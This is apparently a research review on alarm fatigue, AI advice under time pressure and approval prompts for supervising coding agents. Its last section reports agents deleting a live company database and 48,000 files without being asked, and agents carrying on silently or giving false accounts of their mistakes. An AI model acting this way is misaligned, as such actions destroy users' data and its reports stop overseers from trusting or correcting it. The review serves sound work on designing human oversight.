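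These figures are also easy to misapply, because reliability here is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those in which it correctly gives no alarm. The detector in the base-rate example is 95% reliable, far above either estimate, even though 53 of every 54 alarms are false. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It met their 65% standard if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, but not if they left those pairs out. They found no clear link between the share of alarms that were real and how much an aid helped.

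Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### Controllers who kept responding

Frequent false alarms don't always slow people down. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 alerts that warned controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and they did not let aircraft get too close more often.

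Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the radar, so they could judge an alert against what they knew, which gave them a big advantage over a nurse in the corridor. But the study is a weak test of alarm fatigue, because controllers who had already acted weren't depending on the alert.

The alerts were also fairly trustworthy by hospital standards, since about half were real. Other air traffic systems do worse. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were a nuisance, along with 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African system to be false. That system gave only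 about one alert a day, so it is unlikely to overload controllers, but they have little reason to trust its alerts.

### Grading alarms by likelihood

A likelihood alarm has more than one level, so that people can tell a probable danger from a possible one. The detector in the base-rate example could give a red alarm when the evidence passes the threshold at which it flags only 0.1% of safe cases, and a yellow alarm for everything else it now flags:

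| Alarm | Real | False | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 58 | 100 | 37% |
| Yellow | 37 | 4,895 | 0.8% |

A busy nurse can now go to the red alarms first. But the detector is no better than before, and someone who learns to ignore yellow alarms will miss 37 of the 95 dangerous events it detected. The grades only let the person choose the threshold for responding from moment to moment, which is useful if they choose well.

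People may not make good use of the extra information. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants looked for a signal with an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid was quite sensitive, with a d' of 3, but people combined its judgement with their own very inefficiently, and far less well than pairs of people working together. In the vehicle-choosing task, confidence labels on advice also changed how often students rejected the advice without improving their overall accuracy.

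Grading alarms by severity looks more promising. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and milder ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour would delay the response to severe alarms by one second and to milder alarms by about 27 seconds.

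Someone had to be at the bedside to confirm a severe alarm, so we know that staff went to the patient, but not how carefully they then looked. The researchers couldn't tell which alarms were true. In San Francisco, two-thirds of the alarms for a stopped heart were false, so the Swedish staff probably hurried because of how serious a true alarm would be, rather than because severe alarms were usually right.

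### Showing the data behind the alarm

The best controlled evidence supports letting people check an alarm quickly. Manzey and colleagues ran four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, who did a quality-control task with an alarm alongside other work. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were real, depending on the group. When participants could not check the alarms and at most half were real, most participants ignored a substantial number of them.

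In the second experiment, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the raw data behind them, even though checking took time away from another task. This benefit remained when checking took more work, but giving people an extra task affected it. Manzey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bustamante in which only 18% of alarms were real, and access to the data helped people tell these from the false ones. Such access may be why the air traffic controllers, who had the radar in front of them, did not seem to tire of false alerts.

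Hospital equipment often makes checking difficult. The nurses filmed by Bonafide and colleagues got most alarms as text messages that contained only the room number and the word "monitor", so they had to walk to the room to learn more. A message such as "oxygen 84%, weak signal" might let a nurse judge from the corridor how urgent the alarm was. If each message took five seconds to read, 187 of them would take 16 minutes of a shift, compared with three hours for the walks. The study didn't test such messages, so this saving is only a possibility, and nurses would sometimes wrongly decide not to go.

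The right data also have to be on the screen. Drew and colleagues could settle 94% of the heart-rhythm alarms from the seven views of the heart that the monitor recorded, but it displayed only two of them. Sometimes a single clear view proved an alarm false, but the monitor often didn't display that view. An alarm that brought up the clearest view could save the nurse from printing all seven. However, the people who checked the alarms in the study had PhDs and special training, and they weren't caring for patients at the same time.

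A driver with three seconds to decide has little time for any check beyond a look at the road.

### Removing needless alarms

Removing alarms has been tested in real hospitals, which is an advantage over the laboratory work on checking, but the results mostly concern the number of alarms rather than how people respond to those that remain. Changing alarm settings could remove a large number of alarms. One patient in San Francisco had a persistently irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. The patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the irregular-heartbeat alarm into a silent message.

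Changing the alarm limit for one patient, based on what is normal for that person, can remove false alarms while missing fewer dangerous events than raising the threshold for everyone. In a US study summarised in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing by 15% cut needless alarms by 43% with no reported harm to patients. However, harm would be hard to detect because dangerous events are rare.

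A short delay can also help, because many alarms end by themselves. In a 16-bed heart unit in San Francisco, 91% of alarms for a possible shortage of blood to the heart lasted a minute or less, but the medical definition requires the change on the heart monitor to last at least a minute. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted no more than 30 seconds. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but it would also have delayed every real alarm by half a minute, which is a long time for a baby who has stopped breathing.

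It is less clear that staff respond better once there are fewer needless alarms. Ron and colleagues observed the two Israeli units again after nurses gained the authority to set alarm limits. The response rate rose from 65% to 69% in the children's unit and stayed at 50% in the adult unit. Ron and colleagues didn't set out to measure whether the number of alarms fell, so the nurses may have made too few changes to make a noticeable difference.

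In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), nurses who got reminders adjusted alarm limits and paused alarms before procedures more often than a control group. They also responded faster than before, but the reminder may have made them more attentive. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 publications in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* and found that some measures reduced noise or alarms, but the long-term effects were uncertain. They found little direct evidence on whether staff then monitored patients better.

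## Do explanations help hurried people catch an AI's mistakes?

Someone who can see the data behind an alarm can judge whether the alarm is real. A person who gets an answer from an AI must similarly decide whether to accept it. An explanation can help them catch a wrong answer in time if it makes checking the answer faster than solving the problem alone, and if it looks different when the AI is wrong.

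### When is checking faster than solving?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the mazes were easy, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. When the mazes were harder, explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers. People also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money.

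The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They suggest that many earlier experiments found no gain from explanations because checking took as much work as doing the task. For example, if an AI answers a question about a passage, reading its explanation may take as much effort as reading the passage.

Suppose that solving a maze takes 30 seconds and that the AI names the right exit 80% of the time. These are invented times for checking its answer:

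| Explanation | Looks different when the AI is wrong? | Time to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 seconds |
| Written directions to the exit | Yes, they lead into a wall | 25 seconds |
| Path drawn on the maze | Yes, it crosses a wall | 6 seconds |
| "This side of the maze has more open paths" | No | 4 seconds to read, then 30 to solve |

With a limit of ten seconds, people can check the AI's answer only if the explanation draws the path. If they see the path cross a wall, they can reject the answer, but finding the right exit would take another 30 seconds. Rejecting a wrong answer may be enough for a supervisor who can safely stop the system, but a driver who has to choose a manoeuvre also needs the right answer.

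Without a deadline, the person checks every answer and solves the maze only when the AI is wrong. If checking takes *c* seconds, solving takes *s* and the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, this saves time on average when

c + (1 − p) × s < s, or c < p × s

The time limit here is 24 seconds. The drawn path cuts the average time from 30 seconds to 12, while the written directions raise it to 31.

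*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar argument about AI advice in general. It lists 29 tests of whether people with an AI and its explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. They clearly did in five tests, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. In three others, people with the AI did better than either alone, but they did so even without the explanations. Most of the other tests used explanations that showed which words or facts had influenced the AI, which doesn't reveal whether its answer is right.

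The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Neither their review nor the maze experiments tested deadlines of a few seconds.

### Treating aliens against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) tested people in a hurry. Online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. They saw each alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and had to choose the medicine that accounted for the most symptoms. The best choice scored 1, a less effective one scored 0.5 and a wrong one scored 0.

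The AI recommended the best medicine for about 60% of patients, a second-best one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%. It gave a short reason, such as "low blood pressure", that participants could trace through the rules.

In the main experiment, 316 people treated patients for 20 minutes. Half the groups saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each patient. When the timer ran out, it turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened. Over-reliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when its advice was second-best or wrong.

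| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per patient, no timer | Seconds per patient, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix of the three | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

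Hurried people did much better with the AI than without it. Seeing the advice first was fastest and scored about as well as seeing it second, but it also raised the share of bad advice people accepted from 41% to 59%, or about seven more flawed prescriptions per 100 patients. The average score barely reflects this increase, partly because a second-best medicine still earned half a point. A supervisor whose main job is to catch the AI's mistakes would care more about the flawed prescriptions than the average score.

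An explanation can also mislead people who check it and find it correct, as happened with the second-best medicines. People could use the stated reason to confirm that such a medicine would work, but not to find out that a different one would work better. Every group that got advice also got the reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons reduced over-reliance, increased it or had no effect.

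An earlier experiment by the same researchers with 159 people found no clear rise in over-reliance under time pressure when the advice came first (51% without a timer and 56% with one). Each person worked both with and without the timer, and those who started with it kept hurrying after it was removed. This could have hidden an effect, but the larger experiment's result has not been repeated in the same task.

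### People who habitually go along with the AI

Some participants accepted bad advice much more often than others, and they kept doing so. Swaroop and colleagues could use participants' behavior in the first half of a session to predict who would over-rely on the AI in the second half. Personality questionnaires predicted over-reliance only weakly.

The researchers split participants into two equal groups by how often they over-relied on the AI. With the timer running, the group that over-relied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without an AI. The other group scored higher than people without an AI, but not significantly higher than the AI alone. This comparison is partly circular, since accepting bad advice less often tends to raise the score. But a similar pattern appeared when the researchers sorted people by their over-reliance in the first half of the session and compared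 their scores in the second half.

On hard puzzles with the timer, people who habitually over-relied on the AI scored 55% when they saw its advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Answering first slowed the others down without clearly improving their accuracy. A system could identify people who tend to over-rely on it and ask only them to answer first, but this analysis was exploratory and nobody tested such a system. It would also be impractical in a car, where the driver has no time to decide twice.

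### Sticking with the first answer

People who see the AI's answer first may rely on it too much because of anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first answer one sees. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether more time weakens anchoring in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, then showed them an AI's prediction with each new student. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds and could not move on early.

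The researchers reversed eight correct and fairly clear predictions. People rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

If time is scarce, it makes sense to spend it where the AI is most likely to be wrong. In a second experiment with 479 people, some participants got 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. One group also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. These are the accuracy rates for the cases in which the AI had low confidence and was wrong:

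| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds every time | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds because its confidence was low | 37.5% |
| Same, with its confidence shown | 43.8% |

Given the same 25 seconds, people were right far less often when they had seen a wrong prediction than when they had seen none. Showing the AI's confidence recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. The experiment can't separate the effects of the confidence label and the extra time, because nobody saw the label without the time allocation.

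Overall accuracy was 61% to 62% in every group, including the one without an AI. Without the label, people who got extra time only in doubtful cases also agreed less with the AI when its confidence was high. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long pauses made the AI seem worse than it was. A supervisor who gets more time for some decisions should probably know why.

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, by Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), seems to suggest the opposite. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision. The effect of shortening the time before their first answer varied by task.

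These results are consistent if hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they already have. A deadline could then make people over-rely on the AI when they see its answer first, and ignore its good advice when they have already committed to their own answer. No experiment has compared both designs with separate time limits on each step, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

### When a deadline cancels out an explanation

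The most direct test of different explanations under a deadline is *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), which asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. People are right only about 55% of the time on this task. Participants judged each review, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong about half of the 24 reviews.

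One group saw only the verdict. A second also saw words in the review highlighted to show how they had influenced the verdict. A third got a written reason from ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to justify whatever verdict the AI had reached. ChatGPT could write a reason for either verdict, so the reason didn't prove that the verdict was right.

Each person worked under three pay schemes. The first paid 50 cents for each correct answer, the second also deducted 80 cents for each mistake, and the third paid 50 cents only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

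Without a deadline or penalty, the written reasons helped people adopt correct advice and resist wrong advice. This is hard to explain if explanations help by making answers easier to check, because these reasons did not let anyone verify the answer. ChatGPT may have argued less convincingly for wrong verdicts, which would have given readers a clue, but the experiment didn't test that.

The deadline cancelled out this benefit. People given written reasons became significantly worse at adopting correct advice and at resisting wrong advice, and people given highlights also got worse at both. Haduong and Smith attribute this to people relying more on the AI. Greater reliance would explain why people resisted less of the wrong advice, but it would also have led them to adopt more of the correct advice. They seem instead to have become less able to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

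They also hurried more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 when there was no deadline, and leaving ten seconds unused. A visible countdown may therefore do some harm beyond that of having less time.

### A deadline is different from high stakes

An emergency usually combines a deadline with serious consequences, but the two affect people differently. In the hotel experiment, the deadline made people faster, while the threat of losing money made them spend 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the advice. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper also gives the same 30-second average with and without the penalty.

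Taking longer didn't clearly help. People shown written reasons or no explanation were somewhat more likely to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one with the penalty than without it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), which had no deadline, people with more at stake also tended to defer more to wrong advice, though the trend was uncertain. But in the maze experiments, a larger reward reduced over-reliance.

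The difference may be whether people can check the AI's answer. Someone who wants to be right can trace a path through a maze, but they can't work out who wrote a hotel review just by caring more. If that explains the difference, reminding a supervisor of the stakes will help only when they have a quick way to check and enough time to use it.

### Thirty seconds with a language model

In a more recent test with a language model, Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) gave 485 people seven short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

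For six of the seven problems, participants could ask ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for help. The researchers had set it to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short reason. About half the participants had 30 seconds per problem, and the rest had no limit. In another experiment, with 450 people and no time limit, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each problem whether they had been right.

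The table covers only the problems on which people consulted the AI. The d' values are calculated from the rates for each whole group.

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| No reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

The deadline lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% on problems where the AI was available, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. But it did not make people follow wrong advice more often. Even without a deadline, they followed about three-quarters of the wrong advice and could hardly tell it from correct advice.

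Problems like the one with the bat and ball take only a few seconds to check, but people evidently still need a reason to check them. Reward and feedback together more than doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. The experiment can't show which mattered more, and a supervisor who has just seconds to act usually learns too late that the advice was wrong.

Shaw and Nave also found that AI access made people more confident. In their first experiment, which had no deadline, people who could consult the AI rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. People working alone got 45.8% of problems right, while those with the AI got 71.0% right when its answer was correct but only 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong AI answers rose.

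### Which results have held up?

*Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on outside tools "robust" and cites seven studies, including those with the aliens and the hotel reviews. That seems too strong for the narrower question of whether hurried people accept more wrong advice from an AI:

| Task | Time limits compared | Wrong advice accepted, with more time | Wrong advice accepted, with less time |
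|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens, main experiment, advice first | None and 60 seconds | 41% | 59% |
| Aliens, main experiment, own answer first | None and 60 seconds | 36% | 44% |
| Aliens, earlier experiment, advice first | None and 60 seconds | 51% | 56% |
| Student results | 25 and 10 seconds | 33% | 52% |
| Short problems with a language model | None and 30 seconds | 75% | 72% |

The rates for the aliens include second-best advice. Only the first and fourth rows show a clear increase, and in both, people saw the AI's answer before giving their own.

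Reliance also rose slightly under time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where 28 participants assessed pathology images with AI advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), their average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The measure covers both good and bad advice, so the rise isn't necessarily over-reliance. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports nearly the same figures, apparently from the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

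More evidence supports the simpler finding that hurried people make worse decisions even with an AI's help. It appears in the language-model experiment, in the vehicle-choice task and, at much shorter deadlines, in airport security. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. People did worse under the shorter limit, with or without an automated aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations.

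Other findings have much less evidence behind them. The finding that written reasons lose their benefit comes from one experiment, as does the advice to make people who habitually over-rely on the AI answer first. The maze experiments replicated their main finding several times, but one research team ran them all, using one kind of task.

### Do these results apply to trained supervisors?

Most of these participants were online workers who had practised an unfamiliar task for a few minutes and could lose little more than a small bonus. A trained supervisor knows the work and may recognise an error at a glance. Haduong and Smith expect experts to behave differently, because expertise changes how people look for information and can protect them from stress. The account based on the effort of checking also predicts a difference. If training cuts a check from 20 seconds to three, an explanation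 that is useless to a beginner could work well for an expert.

Training doesn't remove the problem. Wrong commands misled commercial pilots in the icing experiment. Emergency medical staff are trained to make fast, risky decisions, but *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) points out that they often use mental shortcuts, which can lead to errors. Swaroop and colleagues cite work suggesting that experts may behave much like online participants, but don't know whether this holds under time pressure.

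The experiment by Salatino and colleagues comes closest to testing a trained supervisor with a few seconds to act. In it, 36 military cadets and officers played drone operators who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. Neither the deadline nor the AI's advice had a reported effect on how often they attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions with 4 seconds than with 15, and less responsible with the AI than without it. The researchers didn't report how often participants accepted wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether training kept them from relying too much on the AI.

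Online experiments also differ from real supervision in how often the AI is wrong. In the experiments with the aliens, the hotel reviews and the language model, the AI's advice was flawed in 40% to 50% of cases, so participants had many chances to notice that it made mistakes. A supervisor may see hundreds of correct decisions before a wrong one. Trained supervisors may be able to check faster than online workers, but the vehicle task suggested that they have less reason to check a highly reliable system.

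## What should an approval prompt tell a person supervising a software agent?

A person gives a software agent a task in ordinary language, such as "fix the login error". A language model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command. A separate program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. A coding agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in a session, often with the same access to the computer as the person who started it.

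At some steps the program stops and shows an approval prompt, a request for permission before the agent acts. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 working agent systems, including company products and open-source projects, and found this kind of approval in 15. The supervisor can typically allow the action, refuse it, or allow all similar actions from then on.

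A software agent waits until its supervisor answers an approval prompt, whereas a car may crash if its driver ignores a takeover request. Supervisors could therefore study each prompt for as long as they need, but many answer within seconds.

### Where the time pressure comes from

Some of the pressure comes from the number of prompts. A request to reorganise one part of a program can produce dozens, and a long session can produce hundreds. In an experiment by Yan, described below, people took about eight seconds to answer each prompt. At that pace, 200 prompts take about 27 minutes. At 30 seconds each, they would take an hour and 40 minutes, which could cancel out much of the time the agent saves.

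People also want to avoid delays. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners. One complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

When no prompt appears, the time pressure comes from the agent's speed. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The outage lasted more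 than 30 hours.

The agent had text instructions to get approval before any destructive action, but the surrounding software didn't enforce them, so no prompt appeared. Nine seconds is about as long as Yan's participants took to answer one prompt, so even someone watching the screen would have had little chance to understand the command and stop it.

Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the agent worked at a steady pace, someone who took eight seconds to notice and react would have lost about 3,800 files.

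### What people do with the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe and a careful person would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is whether they reject dangerous commands.

The software vendor Hyrax describes an Anthropic test in which testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like alarm fatigue from approval prompts. A classifier model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall over the session.

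Without knowing how many safe commands the testers refused, we can't tell whether they lost the ability to recognise dangerous commands or just became readier to approve everything. If they refused 3% of safe commands, as ordinary users do for all prompts, then d' (sensitivity) is about 0.8 and c (bias) is about 1.5. Testers with those values can tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent, but they need very strong evidence before they refuse one. We also need to know how many safe commands the classifier stopped to interpret its 89%, because it would be much less useful if it stopped a large share of them.

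When dangerous commands are rare, approval prompts also take a lot of time for each one the person blocks. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who blocks 13.6% of dangerous commands has to answer about 7,400 prompts to stop one. At eight seconds per prompt, that takes more than 16 hours.

Many experienced users stop answering prompts individually. Anthropic published usage data on this in February 2026, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

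Experienced users may be replacing step-by-step approval with watching the agent and interrupting when it goes wrong. But interruptions may also have risen partly because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have turned it off simply because they had never wanted it. Watching and interrupting works when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it is nearly useless against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

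### What developers say about their own approvals

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. People could choose more than one answer. About a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true figures for skimming and automatic approval are probably higher.

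Developers may be more careful with code than with commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands, changing live systems and reading files that contain passwords.

| Group | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
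|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
| Other developers | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or concern involving agents | 70% |
| Knew of none | 43% |

The difference between the first two groups could easily be chance. The percentages look alarming partly because they count developers who often approved any of seven types of action without close review. For any single type, between 21% and 36% of developers said they did this, with the lowest rate for reading sensitive files.

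People who knew of incidents were less careful, which seems odd. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, though part of that link could come from people who choose high ratings throughout a questionnaire.

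Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to carelessly approve destructive commands, changes to live systems and access to sensitive data. These developers may simply be more careful, but a diff also shows an action's effect, which most approval prompts leave out.

### Prompts that show the command but not its effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports included confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had caused no known damage. User approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. Some reports had both problems.

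In one of the study's examples, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt contained a small program that checked that the file existed, changed "hello" to "replaced" and then searched for the result. A command's length therefore doesn't show how large its effect will be. A short command to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script, which can have a huge effect.

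The study shows that these failures happen because users face so many prompts, each with so little useful information, that automatic approval starts to look reasonable. It can't show how well prompts work overall, since people rarely complain publicly about a mistake they caught.

### One command, several prompts

The command that deleted the PocketOS database is a good test of what an approval prompt could include. *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, by Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, includes the command. The key part of the command was `volumeDelete`, followed by a long code identifying the volume. Here are some invented prompts that could have appeared before it ran.

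| What the prompt shows | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare request | "Allow the agent to continue?" |
| Raw command | "Run volumeDelete on volume 3d2c42fb?" |
| Agent's reason | "Remove a volume to fix the credential mismatch?" |
| Predicted effect | "Delete the live customer database?" |
| Risk | "High risk. Continue?" |
| Reversibility | "This deletion cannot be undone. Continue?" |
| Plan, before work starts | "Find the mismatched credential, correct it and test the login. Delete nothing. Approve this plan?" |

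The bare request gives the supervisor nothing to judge. An expert shown the raw command might notice the word "delete", but would still have to look up the code to find out whether the volume held test data or all of the company's data.

The agent's reason could be worse than no explanation. The agent did want to fix a credential mismatch, but a hurried supervisor could easily approve the action because the reason sounds helpful and leaves out the consequence. In the hotel-review experiment, a language model could likewise write a reason for either verdict.

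Agents also don't reliably report their own mistakes. In the incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. Where possible, the description of an action's effect should therefore come from the software that carries it out rather than from the agent.

The predicted effect is the most useful line here. A supervisor can read "Delete the live customer database" in about two seconds and see that it has nothing to do with a credential mismatch. If the volume held only test data, the prompt would show that, and the supervisor could approve the deletion. The predicted effect should therefore help supervisors tell harmful deletions from safe ones, not just make them warier of every deletion.

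A risk label could still help people decide which prompts to read. If the label appeared on 10 of 200 prompts, a supervisor could spend 30 seconds on each of those ten and finish in five minutes. This works only if the label is accurate and rare. Developers already sort prompts this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. But a supervisor can't tell from the word "high" what is at risk, so the prompt also needs to state what the action would do.

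None of these experiments compares all seven prompts, so their ranking is a judgement based on indirect evidence. Even when a prompt states an action's effect clearly, people may approve actions they should reject. Every prompt in Yan's experiment described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and people still approved many actions that went beyond the assigned tasks.

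### Approving a plan

The advantages of a plan over a prompt for each command are that the supervisor reads the plan once, before the work is under way, and can compare it with the task they had in mind. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, and infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex.

That may be right, but the rates alone don't prove it. A plan contains many choices, so there is more in it to reject. People may also send back a safe plan because they want a different design. We would need to know how often they catch a dangerous step in a plan, as the testers were supposed to catch dangerous commands.

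A plan also can't protect against an action that isn't in it. The PocketOS agent would probably have produced a sensible plan for fixing the credentials, because it only decided on the deletion along the way. The surrounding software has to compare later actions with the plan and stop the agent when they depart from it. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' complaints were often about this kind of drift. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and the agent, still within its permissions, changed others too.

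A refusal can also be ambiguous, because the person may object to the specific command or to the whole approach. One interviewee refused several requests and then found that the agent had continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits they had set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts let people refuse either a single action or an entire approach.

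### Showing whether the action can be undone

How much harm a deletion does depends on whether someone can reverse it. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, an interface through which programs send instructions to a service. At the time, deletions through the API took effect immediately, while people who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

Railway recovered the data and then changed the API. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions through the API can now also be undone for 48 hours, whereas the agent took nine seconds to delete the data. The undo window probably improves safety more than any wording in a prompt, because the supervisor no longer has to understand the command before it runs.

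In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue from 695 documented incidents involving AI agents that what a person can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how the agent is set up, as well as on the model. The same model doing the same task can fail in different ways under different setups. In the PocketOS case, the choice between a website and an API determined whether the user could press "undo".

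Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be undone. Irreversible actions could get a stronger warning or a second confirmation. Practitioners already consider reversibility, and one relied on backups and saved versions to make mistakes recoverable. But the recommendation comes from interviews and a survey, and the study didn't test whether showing this information improves decisions.

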